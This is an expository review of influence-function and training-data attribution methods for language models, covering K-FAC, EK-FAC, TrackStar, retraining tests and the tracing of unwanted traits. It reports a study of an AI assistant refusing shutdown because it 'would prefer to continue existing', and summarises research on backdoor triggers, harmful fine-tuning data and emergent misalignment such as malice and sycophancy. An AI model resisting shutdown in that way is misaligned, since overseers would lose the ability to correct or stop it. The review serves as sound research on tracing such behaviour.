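K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps a Hessian but makes it much smaller, with a separate curvature matrix for each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs a by a matrix of weights, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is then gᵢaⱼ. The curvature matrix needs an average for every pair of weights, which K-FAC splits in two:

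average of (gᵢ aⱼ gₖ aₗ) ≈ average of (gᵢ gₖ) × average of (aⱼ aₗ).

All the averages on the right fit into two small matrices: S, with a row and column for each output, and A, with a row and column for each input. (To estimate them, the program computes g as if the next token were a random draw from the model's own predictions.)

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has about 67 million weights. The table shows the storage it needs at four bytes per number.

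| Curvature matrix for one layer | Numbers stored | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18,000 terabytes |
| K-FAC | 285 million | 1.1 gigabytes |
| EK-FAC | 352 million | 1.4 gigabytes |

If V is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as the weights, then multiplying it by the undamped inverse Hessian gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹. The program has to invert A and S only once, and each new query then takes a few matrix multiplications.

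EK-FAC stores one more number per weight for its measured curvatures. These measurements are especially useful for text, because the gradient of a passage is a sum over its tokens. The average squared gradient would grow in proportion to the number of tokens if their contributions were unrelated, and with the square of that number if they were identical. Grammar may vary from one token to the next while the topic stays the same, so no single scaling factor suits every direction. EK-FAC avoids this problem by measuring the curvature with the complete summed gradients.

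Even EK-FAC needs more than five times as much memory for this layer as the weights do. For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting A and S into blocks and ignoring the interactions between blocks. They also left out the attention parameters, which let each token draw on earlier ones, and used only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving out attention on a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its attention and perceptron layers. This lowered the accuracy of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 and reduced the scoring time by about a quarter.

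Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and was far faster with several queries. These comparisons don't show how well the scores predict the effects of retraining.

### Compressing the gradients

EK-FAC makes each query cheap, but the training gradients are still too large to store. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, addressed this with TrackStar, which turns the gradient of each text into a short list of numbers:

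1. Divide each entry of the gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser recorded during training.
2. Multiply the result by a random matrix that reduces it to 65,536 numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve dot products.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R holds the average products of the compressed gradients and stands in for the Hessian.
4. Divide by the length of the resulting vector.

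The score is the dot product of the query's list and the training text's list. Each list includes half of the curvature correction, so the dot product applies the full correction, R⁻¹, from the influence formula.

A program can compute the list for a training text once and reuse it for every later query. For a model with eight billion parameters, the lists for all of C4 took up 87 terabytes, over 100,000 times less than the full gradients would. The compression loses some detail. For this model, results were still improving with longer lists when Chang and colleagues reached their memory limit at 65,536 numbers per list.

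They also had to change R. Their queries were facts in a fixed form, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", and the top results often matched only the form. They therefore calculated R mostly from the queries' gradients, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. Some top results still matched only the form. For example, for the query stating that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage in C4 was about a city named after Robert Gerlaw.

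### Normalisation and very short texts

TrackStar's last step, normalisation, divides each vector by its length. Like relative influence, this keeps a few outliers from topping every list. In language models the outliers are often long documents, because their gradients add up contributions from many tokens. Without normalisation, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages.

Normalisation can also have the opposite effect and favour very short texts. Suppose that, after compression and correction, the query's gradient is (1, 0). A long article has the gradient (3, 4), because only part of it concerns the query. A one-line comment has the gradient (0.5, 0.1). The article's effect on the query is six times as large, 3 against 0.5. But its normalised score is only 3/5 = 0.6, while the comment scores 0.98 because its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's.

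In one published example, the query was that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The second most influential of 365 million passages was a reader's comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in its title: "I love this song. Thanks for posting it!!" For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a single line of recording details for an orchestra in Amsterdam. Chang and colleagues suggest that, for rare names, the model may be guessing from names and nationalities, which could also explain the song comment's high rank. They did not test whether the texts ranked so high because they were short.

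A normalised score also no longer estimates a change in loss. We can use it to rank texts, but a score of 0.9 doesn't measure how much the model would change without the text.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that move the model

Chang and colleagues scored every passage in C4 for 5,415 facts. They used another model to judge whether any of the top ten passages for each fact supported it. They also trained the finished model for one extra step on each of these passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For comparison, they ran BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning.

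| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient similarity | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient similarity, normalised | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Both gradient similarity methods include TrackStar's first two steps, so the table shows that normalisation made by far the largest difference.

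Text search is clearly better for finding where a fact appears in the data. Chang and colleagues argue that TrackStar is better at finding which passages influence the model, because the passages it retrieves raise the answer's probability more. But this test resembles TrackStar's own calculation, since both concern the effect of one small training step on the finished model. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training might have little further effect by the end, and would then score low on both.

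Small tests of influence methods can mislead. TRAK, an earlier method based on compressed gradients, did reasonably well at picking out the right sentences from about 300 candidates per fact, but it almost never found one among 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

The scores can help with debugging too. The model's answers on 1,592 of the facts were marked wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were in fact right. For instance, the test data listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian, and the model had answered "actor".

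### Searching a sample

Most studies score only a sample of the training data. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the sample. One was to take the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This takes little compute, but it misses any influence from texts that express the same idea in different words.

The other was to scan random texts and share the work among queries. They compressed the query gradients instead of the training gradients, so they could keep hundreds of queries in memory. As the program computed each training gradient, it scored the text for all the queries at once, then discarded the gradient. They estimated from the distribution of scores that scanning about five million random texts would usually find as many highly influential ones as the word search. In practice they scanned at least ten million.

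Random sampling works well if thousands of texts contribute to an answer, but not if only a few do. A sample of five million documents from a billion contains one document in 200. If a dozen documents mention an obscure fact, the sample will miss all of them about 94% of the time, and the highest-ranked texts will then be ones that matter less.

Several software libraries now handle these calculations. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compare their library with three others: Kronfluence, which implements K-FAC and EK-FAC, and LogIX and Bergson, which can compress gradients and save them for reuse. dattri-LLM can store a layer's gradient as the lists a and g for each token, without multiplying them together. For the layer in the storage table and a text of 512 tokens, this takes 10.5 million numbers instead of 67 million and loses no information. With long texts the full gradient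 can be more efficient, so the library estimates which form will be more efficient and uses that one.

dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative, and it ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 GPUs. Each speed test scored only 512 training texts, however, so scoring a whole corpus for a model of that size remains a much larger job.

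### Shared words in small models, shared themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it "would prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query. One said that a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal asks its human crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

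Other queries showed the same pattern. For a word problem about a girl selling clips, an influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's top texts included worked mathematical problems. The researchers also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, English texts that had influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

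The themes were clearest when the researchers used only the middle layers. Scores from the lower or upper layers mostly picked out texts with matching words. A calculation limited to the last layer, such as the one Pezeshkpour and colleagues used with BERT, may therefore miss the more abstract connections in a large language model.

Even in the largest model, influence depended heavily on word order. To test this, the researchers wrote training texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. The query gave the office and left the name to be filled in. Texts that gave the office before the name had high influence, even with different wording, while texts that gave the name first had much less. Deleting the office from the name-first texts didn't change their influence, so it came from the name alone.

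Translation showed a similar effect. One text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, the influence was 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the words it has read in its lower layers and the words it is about to predict in its upper layers. Learning to predict the office from the name Zorald Pfaff would then change different parameters from learning to predict the name from the office. They add that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, so knowledge might still transfer from one order to the other during actual training.

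### Reasoning and factual questions

If a language model answers a mathematical question by recalling the answer, a few texts containing that answer should have high influence, and those texts should differ from question to question. If it has learned a method, the same texts should influence its answers to many similar questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to look for these patterns in models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The study scored about 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for factual questions and for three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

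For the factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed between questions and often contained the answer. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on others of the same kind. The top documents rarely contained the answers to these problems, but often showed how to solve such problems with formulas or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models draw on procedures in the data when they reason.

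The contrast between the two kinds of question is good evidence against simple recall, but the factual results are harder to explain. Sindlinger and colleagues note that documents supporting the fact were among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In the other cases, the model may have learned the fact from less direct evidence, or the scores may not have identified the documents it learned from.

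### Adding up influence by kind of text

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged influence scores over large groups of documents because they considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They studied OLMo3-7B, whose developers published its training data. Classifiers sorted the web pages and scanned documents by topic and format into 576 bins (24 topics times 24 formats), such as question-and-answer forums about social life. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, 5.68 million in all, and scored them with TrackStar in the Bergson library. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

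The queries came from four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA (everyday social situations), ARC-Challenge (scientific reasoning), and the social science and STEM sections of MMLU (knowledge). For each test, the researchers averaged the scores in each bin and rescaled the 576 averages to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

For SocialIQA, the most influential formats were customer support, FAQs and question-and-answer forums, and literature and social life also had a positive influence. Documentation was the most influential format for the other three tests. SocialIQA's influence profile over the 576 bins correlated at no more than 0.22 with any of the others, which correlated with one another at 0.53 or more. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social reasoning draws on different parts of the data.

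This contrast may depend heavily on one strange bin, customer support texts about literature, which scored 16.0 for SocialIQA and −7.31 for MMLU social sciences. The squares of the 576 rescaled SocialIQA scores add up to 576, and this bin contributes 256, or 44% of the variation in the profile. If the reported figures are ordinary Pearson correlations, removing the bin would raise SocialIQA's correlation with MMLU social sciences from 0.22 to about 0.6. The bin also adds 0.67 to SocialIQA's averages for both literature and customer support. Matlin and colleagues say that a comparison of the whole profiles shows the effect is not due to one bin, but that comparison includes this bin.

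Averaging 10,000 documents reduces independent random errors by a factor of 100, but it doesn't remove an error that affects a whole bin, such as any advantage that normalisation gives to short texts. The sample also leaves out the collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, because the classifiers were designed for web pages. We would most expect to find support for scientific reasoning in those collections.

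To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to do worse on chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents did clearly more damage (p ≈ 10⁻⁵). The evidence for a difference was weak on MMLU STEM and not significant on MMLU social sciences, and on ARC-Challenge unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage. The check therefore supports the scores on one test out of four. Even on that test, unlearning a document is different from training a model without it.

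### Reading the texts afterwards

Apart from the unlearning, people reached these conclusions about themes and methods by reading or sorting the influential texts after the calculation. The scene with Hal seems to explain the assistant's refusal because both are about wanting to survive. The high score could have come from that theme, from a computer talking politely in the first person, or from Hal saying that it enjoys working with humans, much as the assistant says that it enjoys living. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that in influence studies generally, a text may rank highly because of a feature that tends to occur alongside the one the researcher has in mind.

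The published examples are also often selected. Grosse and colleagues noticed that texts whose influence came from a few tokens tended to look irrelevant, so they marked the most extreme cases as spurious and usually showed the next text on the list instead. They say they don't know whether such texts are errors or real influences. If some are real, the published examples make the models' use of their training data look more meaningful than it is.

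The absence of a type of text from the top of a list is also hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues found no influential texts about complex plans, and took this as weak evidence that the assistant was imitating stories about AI instead of planning to protect itself. They acknowledge that an ability to plan could come from so many texts that none would stand out. The refusal also came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores were computed for smaller models that had only been pretrained.

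Removing a single text and retraining would not settle these questions, because chance differences between training runs could easily hide the effect. In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that removing the text should lower the probability of the whole reply by only about 10%. To find out whether stories like Hal's taught the model to refuse, researchers would have to remove all such stories from the data and pretrain the model again.

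## Tests that remove the evidence and retrain the language model

Small language models can be retrained many times to measure the effect of removing training data, whereas nobody is likely to pretrain a 52-billion-parameter model again without stories like Hal's. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained small models to test influence scores against a known answer. They removed all the training sentences with a certain property, trained a second model on the rest, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The first model presumably learned to answer those queries from the removed sentences, so a good influence method should rank these sentences highly.

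### Taking a grammatical pattern out of the data

The models use the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and have 125 or 356 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. The grammar results below are for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, where only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

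| Pattern removed | Example pair | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the pattern | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Question word with its noun | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
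| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |

Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question nearby.

Three of the four removals lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing or below. The exception was the removal of "there are", possibly because some examples stayed in the data. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, their filter caught only 78% of the sentences with this pattern. The filter for questions caught 62%, and only 62% of the sentences it selected had the pattern. For the other two patterns, they removed every sentence that contained a word from a list.

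### How many of the top ten were removed sentences?

Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million training sentences for each query. They calculated each sentence's influence on the grammatical member of the pair, subtracted its influence on the ungrammatical one, and ranked the sentences by the difference. A training sentence that is only about boys should have a similar influence on "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", so the subtraction largely cancels that influence.

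The next table shows the average share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed data.

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word with its noun | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

BM25, the search formula based on shared words, scored 100% on reflexives. This was nearly guaranteed, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive. After the subtraction, BM25 searches only for sentences containing "himself", all of which were in the removed data. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

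Most of the remaining sentences in K-FAC's top tens were related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For reflexives, the share of removed sentences in the top tens was much higher in models trained on less data. The low figure of 30% may therefore partly reflect a larger model learning from more varied evidence, which counts as a miss in this test.

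The figures also depend on how the researchers decide which queries a model has learned. Their tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but leaves the other reflexives whole, which lowers the probability of sentences containing "himself". When they adjusted the probabilities for length, K-FAC's result for reflexives rose from 30% to 46%. Its result for negative polarity items fell from 51% to 28%, but only eight queries remained.

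Someone tracing a chatbot's reply usually has no matching wrong reply whose influence scores they could subtract. For "there are" sentences and questions, ranking by influence on the grammatical sentence alone worked about as well as ranking by the difference, but it worked much less well for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### What the curvature correction added

All three influence methods in this test compress and normalise the gradients, so the differences in their results come mainly from the curvature correction. K-FAC did best on all four patterns. Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity, which has no correction, as consistently the weakest, but it did far better than TrackStar on questions.

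TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on facts. Its correction gives less weight to whatever the queries share, which in a set of grammatical queries includes the grammatical pattern itself. This might explain TrackStar's poor result on questions, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

In a smaller test, EK-FAC's extra measurements raised the average over the four patterns only from 55.9% to 56.1%. Hong and colleagues had found that these measurements mattered much more in small digit networks, but with a different measure of success.

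### Facts that survived the removal of their evidence

The factual test used a multiple-choice benchmark called BEAR, with questions such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. They considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appear together in at least ten training sentences. Only 601 facts met this threshold in the original data, so they also trained a model on English Wikipedia, where 3,221 did.

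For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers removed the sentences that named both of its entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. They made this exception because deleting every mention of an entity as common as France would have changed too much else.

Accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with the original data and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia, partly because the models got few of the facts right to begin with. The retrained models also got some facts right that the original models had got wrong, which offset part of the loss.

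| Training data | Facts known before | Lost | Kept | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 113 | 52 | 61 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 659 | 261 | 398 | 158 |

More than half of the known facts were still answered correctly after the removal. A model could have learned them from the remaining sentences about a common entity, from names that the filter didn't recognise, or from related facts. It could also have guessed them from how common each answer is. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the answers that became correct only after the removal to the multiple-choice format. If the sentences about Warsaw are gone, for instance, "Warsaw" no longer competes with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

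The facts that survived can't be used to test influence scores, because nobody knows which sentences taught them to the model. That leaves 52 and 261 queries, some of which may be included by chance. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and the two saw their data in different orders, so a model could lose a barely learned fact even if no evidence had been removed. Some of the new correct answers may also be due to chance. Training a second model on the full data would show how many facts change by chance alone.

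On the remaining queries, at most 35% of the top ten sentences from the original data named both entities, and at most 26% of those from Wikipedia did. In K-FAC's top tens from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences named only one entity and 19% named both. The scoring counted a sentence naming one entity as a miss even if the filter had removed it, so the methods probably found removed data more often than these percentages suggest.

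Some of those sentences are still poor explanations. About 22% of those in the top ten were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Sentences that help without containing the pattern

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, William Dai, Zhenghao Herbert Zhou and colleagues tested whether influential sentences without a grammatical pattern help a model learn it. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC and set aside those that matched a hand-written filter for the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting parameters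 with the rest of the data in the same order. They tested the models on different pairs from those used for the ranking.

For every pattern and every model, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across patterns, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest also lowered accuracy less. Removing a pattern's influential sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

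This is good evidence that the rankings identify data that matters, because the researchers measured the effect of removal directly and controlled for the order of the data. It doesn't show that the score of a single sentence is accurate. The largest drops in accuracy also tended to come from patterns the models had barely learned, where a small change can reverse many answers. Because the test pairs came from the same templates as the query pairs, the removal may have affected how the models handle particular wordings more than their knowledge of the rule.

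The narrower the filter for direct evidence, the more sentences count as indirect. One test pair contrasts "themselves" with "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause ("A lot of patients who can sell some couch"). The influential sentences for this pattern included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Dai and colleagues count this sentence as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause, but Sindlinger and colleagues would have removed it as direct evidence because it contains a reflexive. The two studies' figures for direct evidence therefore can't be compared. In Dai and colleagues' study, direct evidence made up less than 19% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for 14 of the 15 patterns.

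### Must a text state a fact to teach it?

A simpler test for facts is to check whether the highest-ranked texts state them. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with one entity blanked out. They tested facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, because it had presumably learned these from the sentences that state them. They used TracIn and a search for similar internal representations, because influence functions would have taken too much computation.

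They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first text that states a fact, averaged over all the facts. Multiplied by 100, it is 100 if that text always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. BM25 scored 77.6, TracIn at most 62.4, and a combination of TracIn and similarity 67.7. The test even favoured the methods that use the model, because they had to rank the right sentences against only about 300 others. BM25 would have scored the same against the complete dataset.

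Real text favours BM25 over TracIn because the query often shares words with the sentences that state the fact, and because the model may have partly learned the fact in pretraining, in which case its gradients during fine-tuning are too small to be informative. Akyürek and colleagues removed both advantages by inventing facts about entities with several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". On these facts, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 scored 87.7.

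*FASTTRACK* (2024) also found that BM25 did much worse when the texts were paraphrased and sometimes returned texts that contradicted the fact. TracIn tended to return sentences with the same blanked-out word, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

On real facts, BM25 kept its lead when Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. It scored 59.2 and TrackStar 36.5.

As with C4, however, one extra training step on TrackStar's results raised the probability of the right answer more than a step on BM25's did (0.90 percentage points against 0.41). Even sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 points. Chang and colleagues suggest several ways that texts which don't state the fact could help. A passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam is evidence that the person's native language was Dutch, and frequent mentions of New York could make the model more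 likely to give that answer to any question about a city.

Retraining offers more independent support, since the extra-step test favours TrackStar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Rahul Nadkarni and colleagues, who found that removing only the sentences that named both entities did not fully prevent a model from learning the fact. Other texts must have contributed, unless the filter missed some of the direct statements. Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiment removed both kinds of text at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

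The disagreement may also shrink as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top results contained the fact more often for larger models and later in training.

### When simple similarity does better

The most negative results come from fine-tuning. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language models Llama 2 and Mistral. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They compared three gradient-based methods with a search for training examples that produce similar internal states in the model. Two of the gradient-based methods, LiSSA and DataInf, approximate the inverse Hessian, and the third leaves it out.

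One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with 90% of harmful test requests after fine-tuning on the mixture, but only 0.5% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were responsible. In other tests, the right answer was a training example of the same type as the query, or one with the same backdoor trigger (a phrase that makes the model misbehave). The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was of the expected kind.

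| Test | Gradient-based methods | Similar internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, five types | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations, ten types | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems, ten types | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One backdoor trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Five backdoor triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

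A similarity search is naturally suited to finding examples of the same type. But it also gave better models on emotions and sentence transformations when Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models using only the examples that each method selected. It was weak at finding the rest of a group. When 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 examples contained about half of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral.

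Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures. The first is that damping overwhelms the Hessian. In a model fine-tuned with LoRA, the loss is nearly flat in most directions. The damped inverse in those directions is close to 1/λ, so it barely corrects for curvature. LiSSA's results were almost identical to those of the method with no Hessian, which fits this explanation.

However, a few steep directions can matter a lot. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse is 10 in a flat direction but only 0.099 where the curvature is 10. If the training gradients lie mainly along the steep directions, an accurate correction would change the scores considerably. K-FAC did better than gradient similarity in Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, which suggests that a correction can help, although those models were much smaller and didn't use LoRA.

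The second proposed cause is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while similarity worked well at every checkpoint.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning on harmful ones, but only the harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests. This comparison measures only the distance moved, not the direction. An influence score multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so two movements of the same length can produce very different scores. The result is therefore weak evidence against the formula.

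Another possible cause is that Li and colleagues' formula doesn't normalise the gradients, which could let a few harmless outliers top the list for most queries. That could explain why, when 8% of the data was harmful, all three gradient-based methods did worse with Llama 2 than choosing examples at random, which would have been right 8% of the time. Normalisation made the largest difference in Chang and colleagues' tests, and leaving it out lowered TracIn's best score by 33 points in Akyürek and colleagues' test.

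### Do attribution methods agree with one another?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients (including influence functions), the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and dataset. They didn't retrain the models to test these scores, so the study can't show which method is right when two disagree.

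Methods from different families agreed little, and this held across models. Even within a family, agreement on the full ranking was often only moderate. Schoenegger and Roth therefore added a test that used the difference between one method's scores for two documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and embedding models.

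The correlation between the rankings from influence functions and gradient similarity was negligible, but one method's scores predicted the other's choices between pairs of documents well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking, and that a low correlation doesn't necessarily rule out using one in place of the other.

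But a ranking is fully determined by its pairwise comparisons. Kendall's correlation, one of the measures in the study, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two rankings that agree on 75% of pairs therefore have a correlation of 0.5, not zero.

Both results are possible because the pairwise test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. If one method reverses the other's order, the test still predicts every pair correctly. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two rankings agree for some queries and are reversed for others. Someone who computed only the gradient similarities would not know which applied to a given query, and could mistake the most opposing examples for the most supporting ones.

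## Tracing unwanted traits in fine-tuned language models

A company might fine-tune a language model and find that it now flatters its users or gives them malicious advice. Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough for the company to compute an influence score for every example, delete the worst ones and fine-tune again. But an influence score measures an example's effect on a single quantity, and a trait like malice can appear in many different replies.

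### Why one sample reply is a poor target

The usual query is the loss on one reply that shows the trait. This loss is a sum over all the reply's tokens, most of which may have more to do with its subject than with the trait. Suppose a malicious reply has 90 tokens about its subject and 10 that carry the malice. A harmless training text on the same subject raises the log-probability of each subject token by 0.01, which lowers the loss by 0.9. A malicious text on another subject raises the log-probability of each malicious token by 0.05, which lowers the loss by only 0.5, so the harmless text ranks higher.

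*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of neutral answers and extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. The researchers grouped the influential training examples by theme. With ordinary influence functions, which measured influence on the reply's loss, the leading themes included legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers measured influence on the unwanted trait instead, the leading themes included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, and most of that influence came from the extreme opinions.

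### Targeting a direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits, so that a text's activations lie further along the direction when the trait is present. Kowal and colleagues use such a direction, v, as the target. Let f_v(q, θ) be the dot product of v and the activations for a sample reply q. The score of a training example z is then

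−(1/n) ∇f_v(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The same substitution lets an auditor trace a gap between two groups of people. The minus sign gives a positive score to examples that encourage the trait. The calculation still needs sample replies. Kowal and colleagues used either the single reply or the five replies that a language model had rated as showing the trait most strongly, and the choice made little difference.

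They also derived two shortcuts that need neither gradients nor a Hessian. The table shows what each method measures and how long it took to score 1,000 training examples. The times for the two slow methods exclude the time spent estimating and inverting the Hessian.

| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | effect on the loss of a sample reply | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | effect on the sample reply's activations along v | 1,170 |
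| Projection difference | how much further along v the training reply lies than the model's own reply to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector filter | how far along v the training reply lies | 57 |

The vector filter can flag examples that would change the model little. If a training reply lies at 5.0 along v and the model's own reply already lies at 4.8, the vector filter gives a score of 5.0 and the projection difference gives 0.2. But both shortcuts work on the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning. Both are crude approximations because they replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how a parameter change due to one text affects the activations for another.

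### Deleting the examples and fine-tuning again

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes a model misbehave more broadly. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half the examples in each were bad and half were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B with LoRA, and another language model rated the results for "evil" and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they removed the examples that the methods ranked highest or lowest and fine-tuned again.

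Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. For example, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on all the insecure code data, and roughly ten times higher after training on a selected subset.

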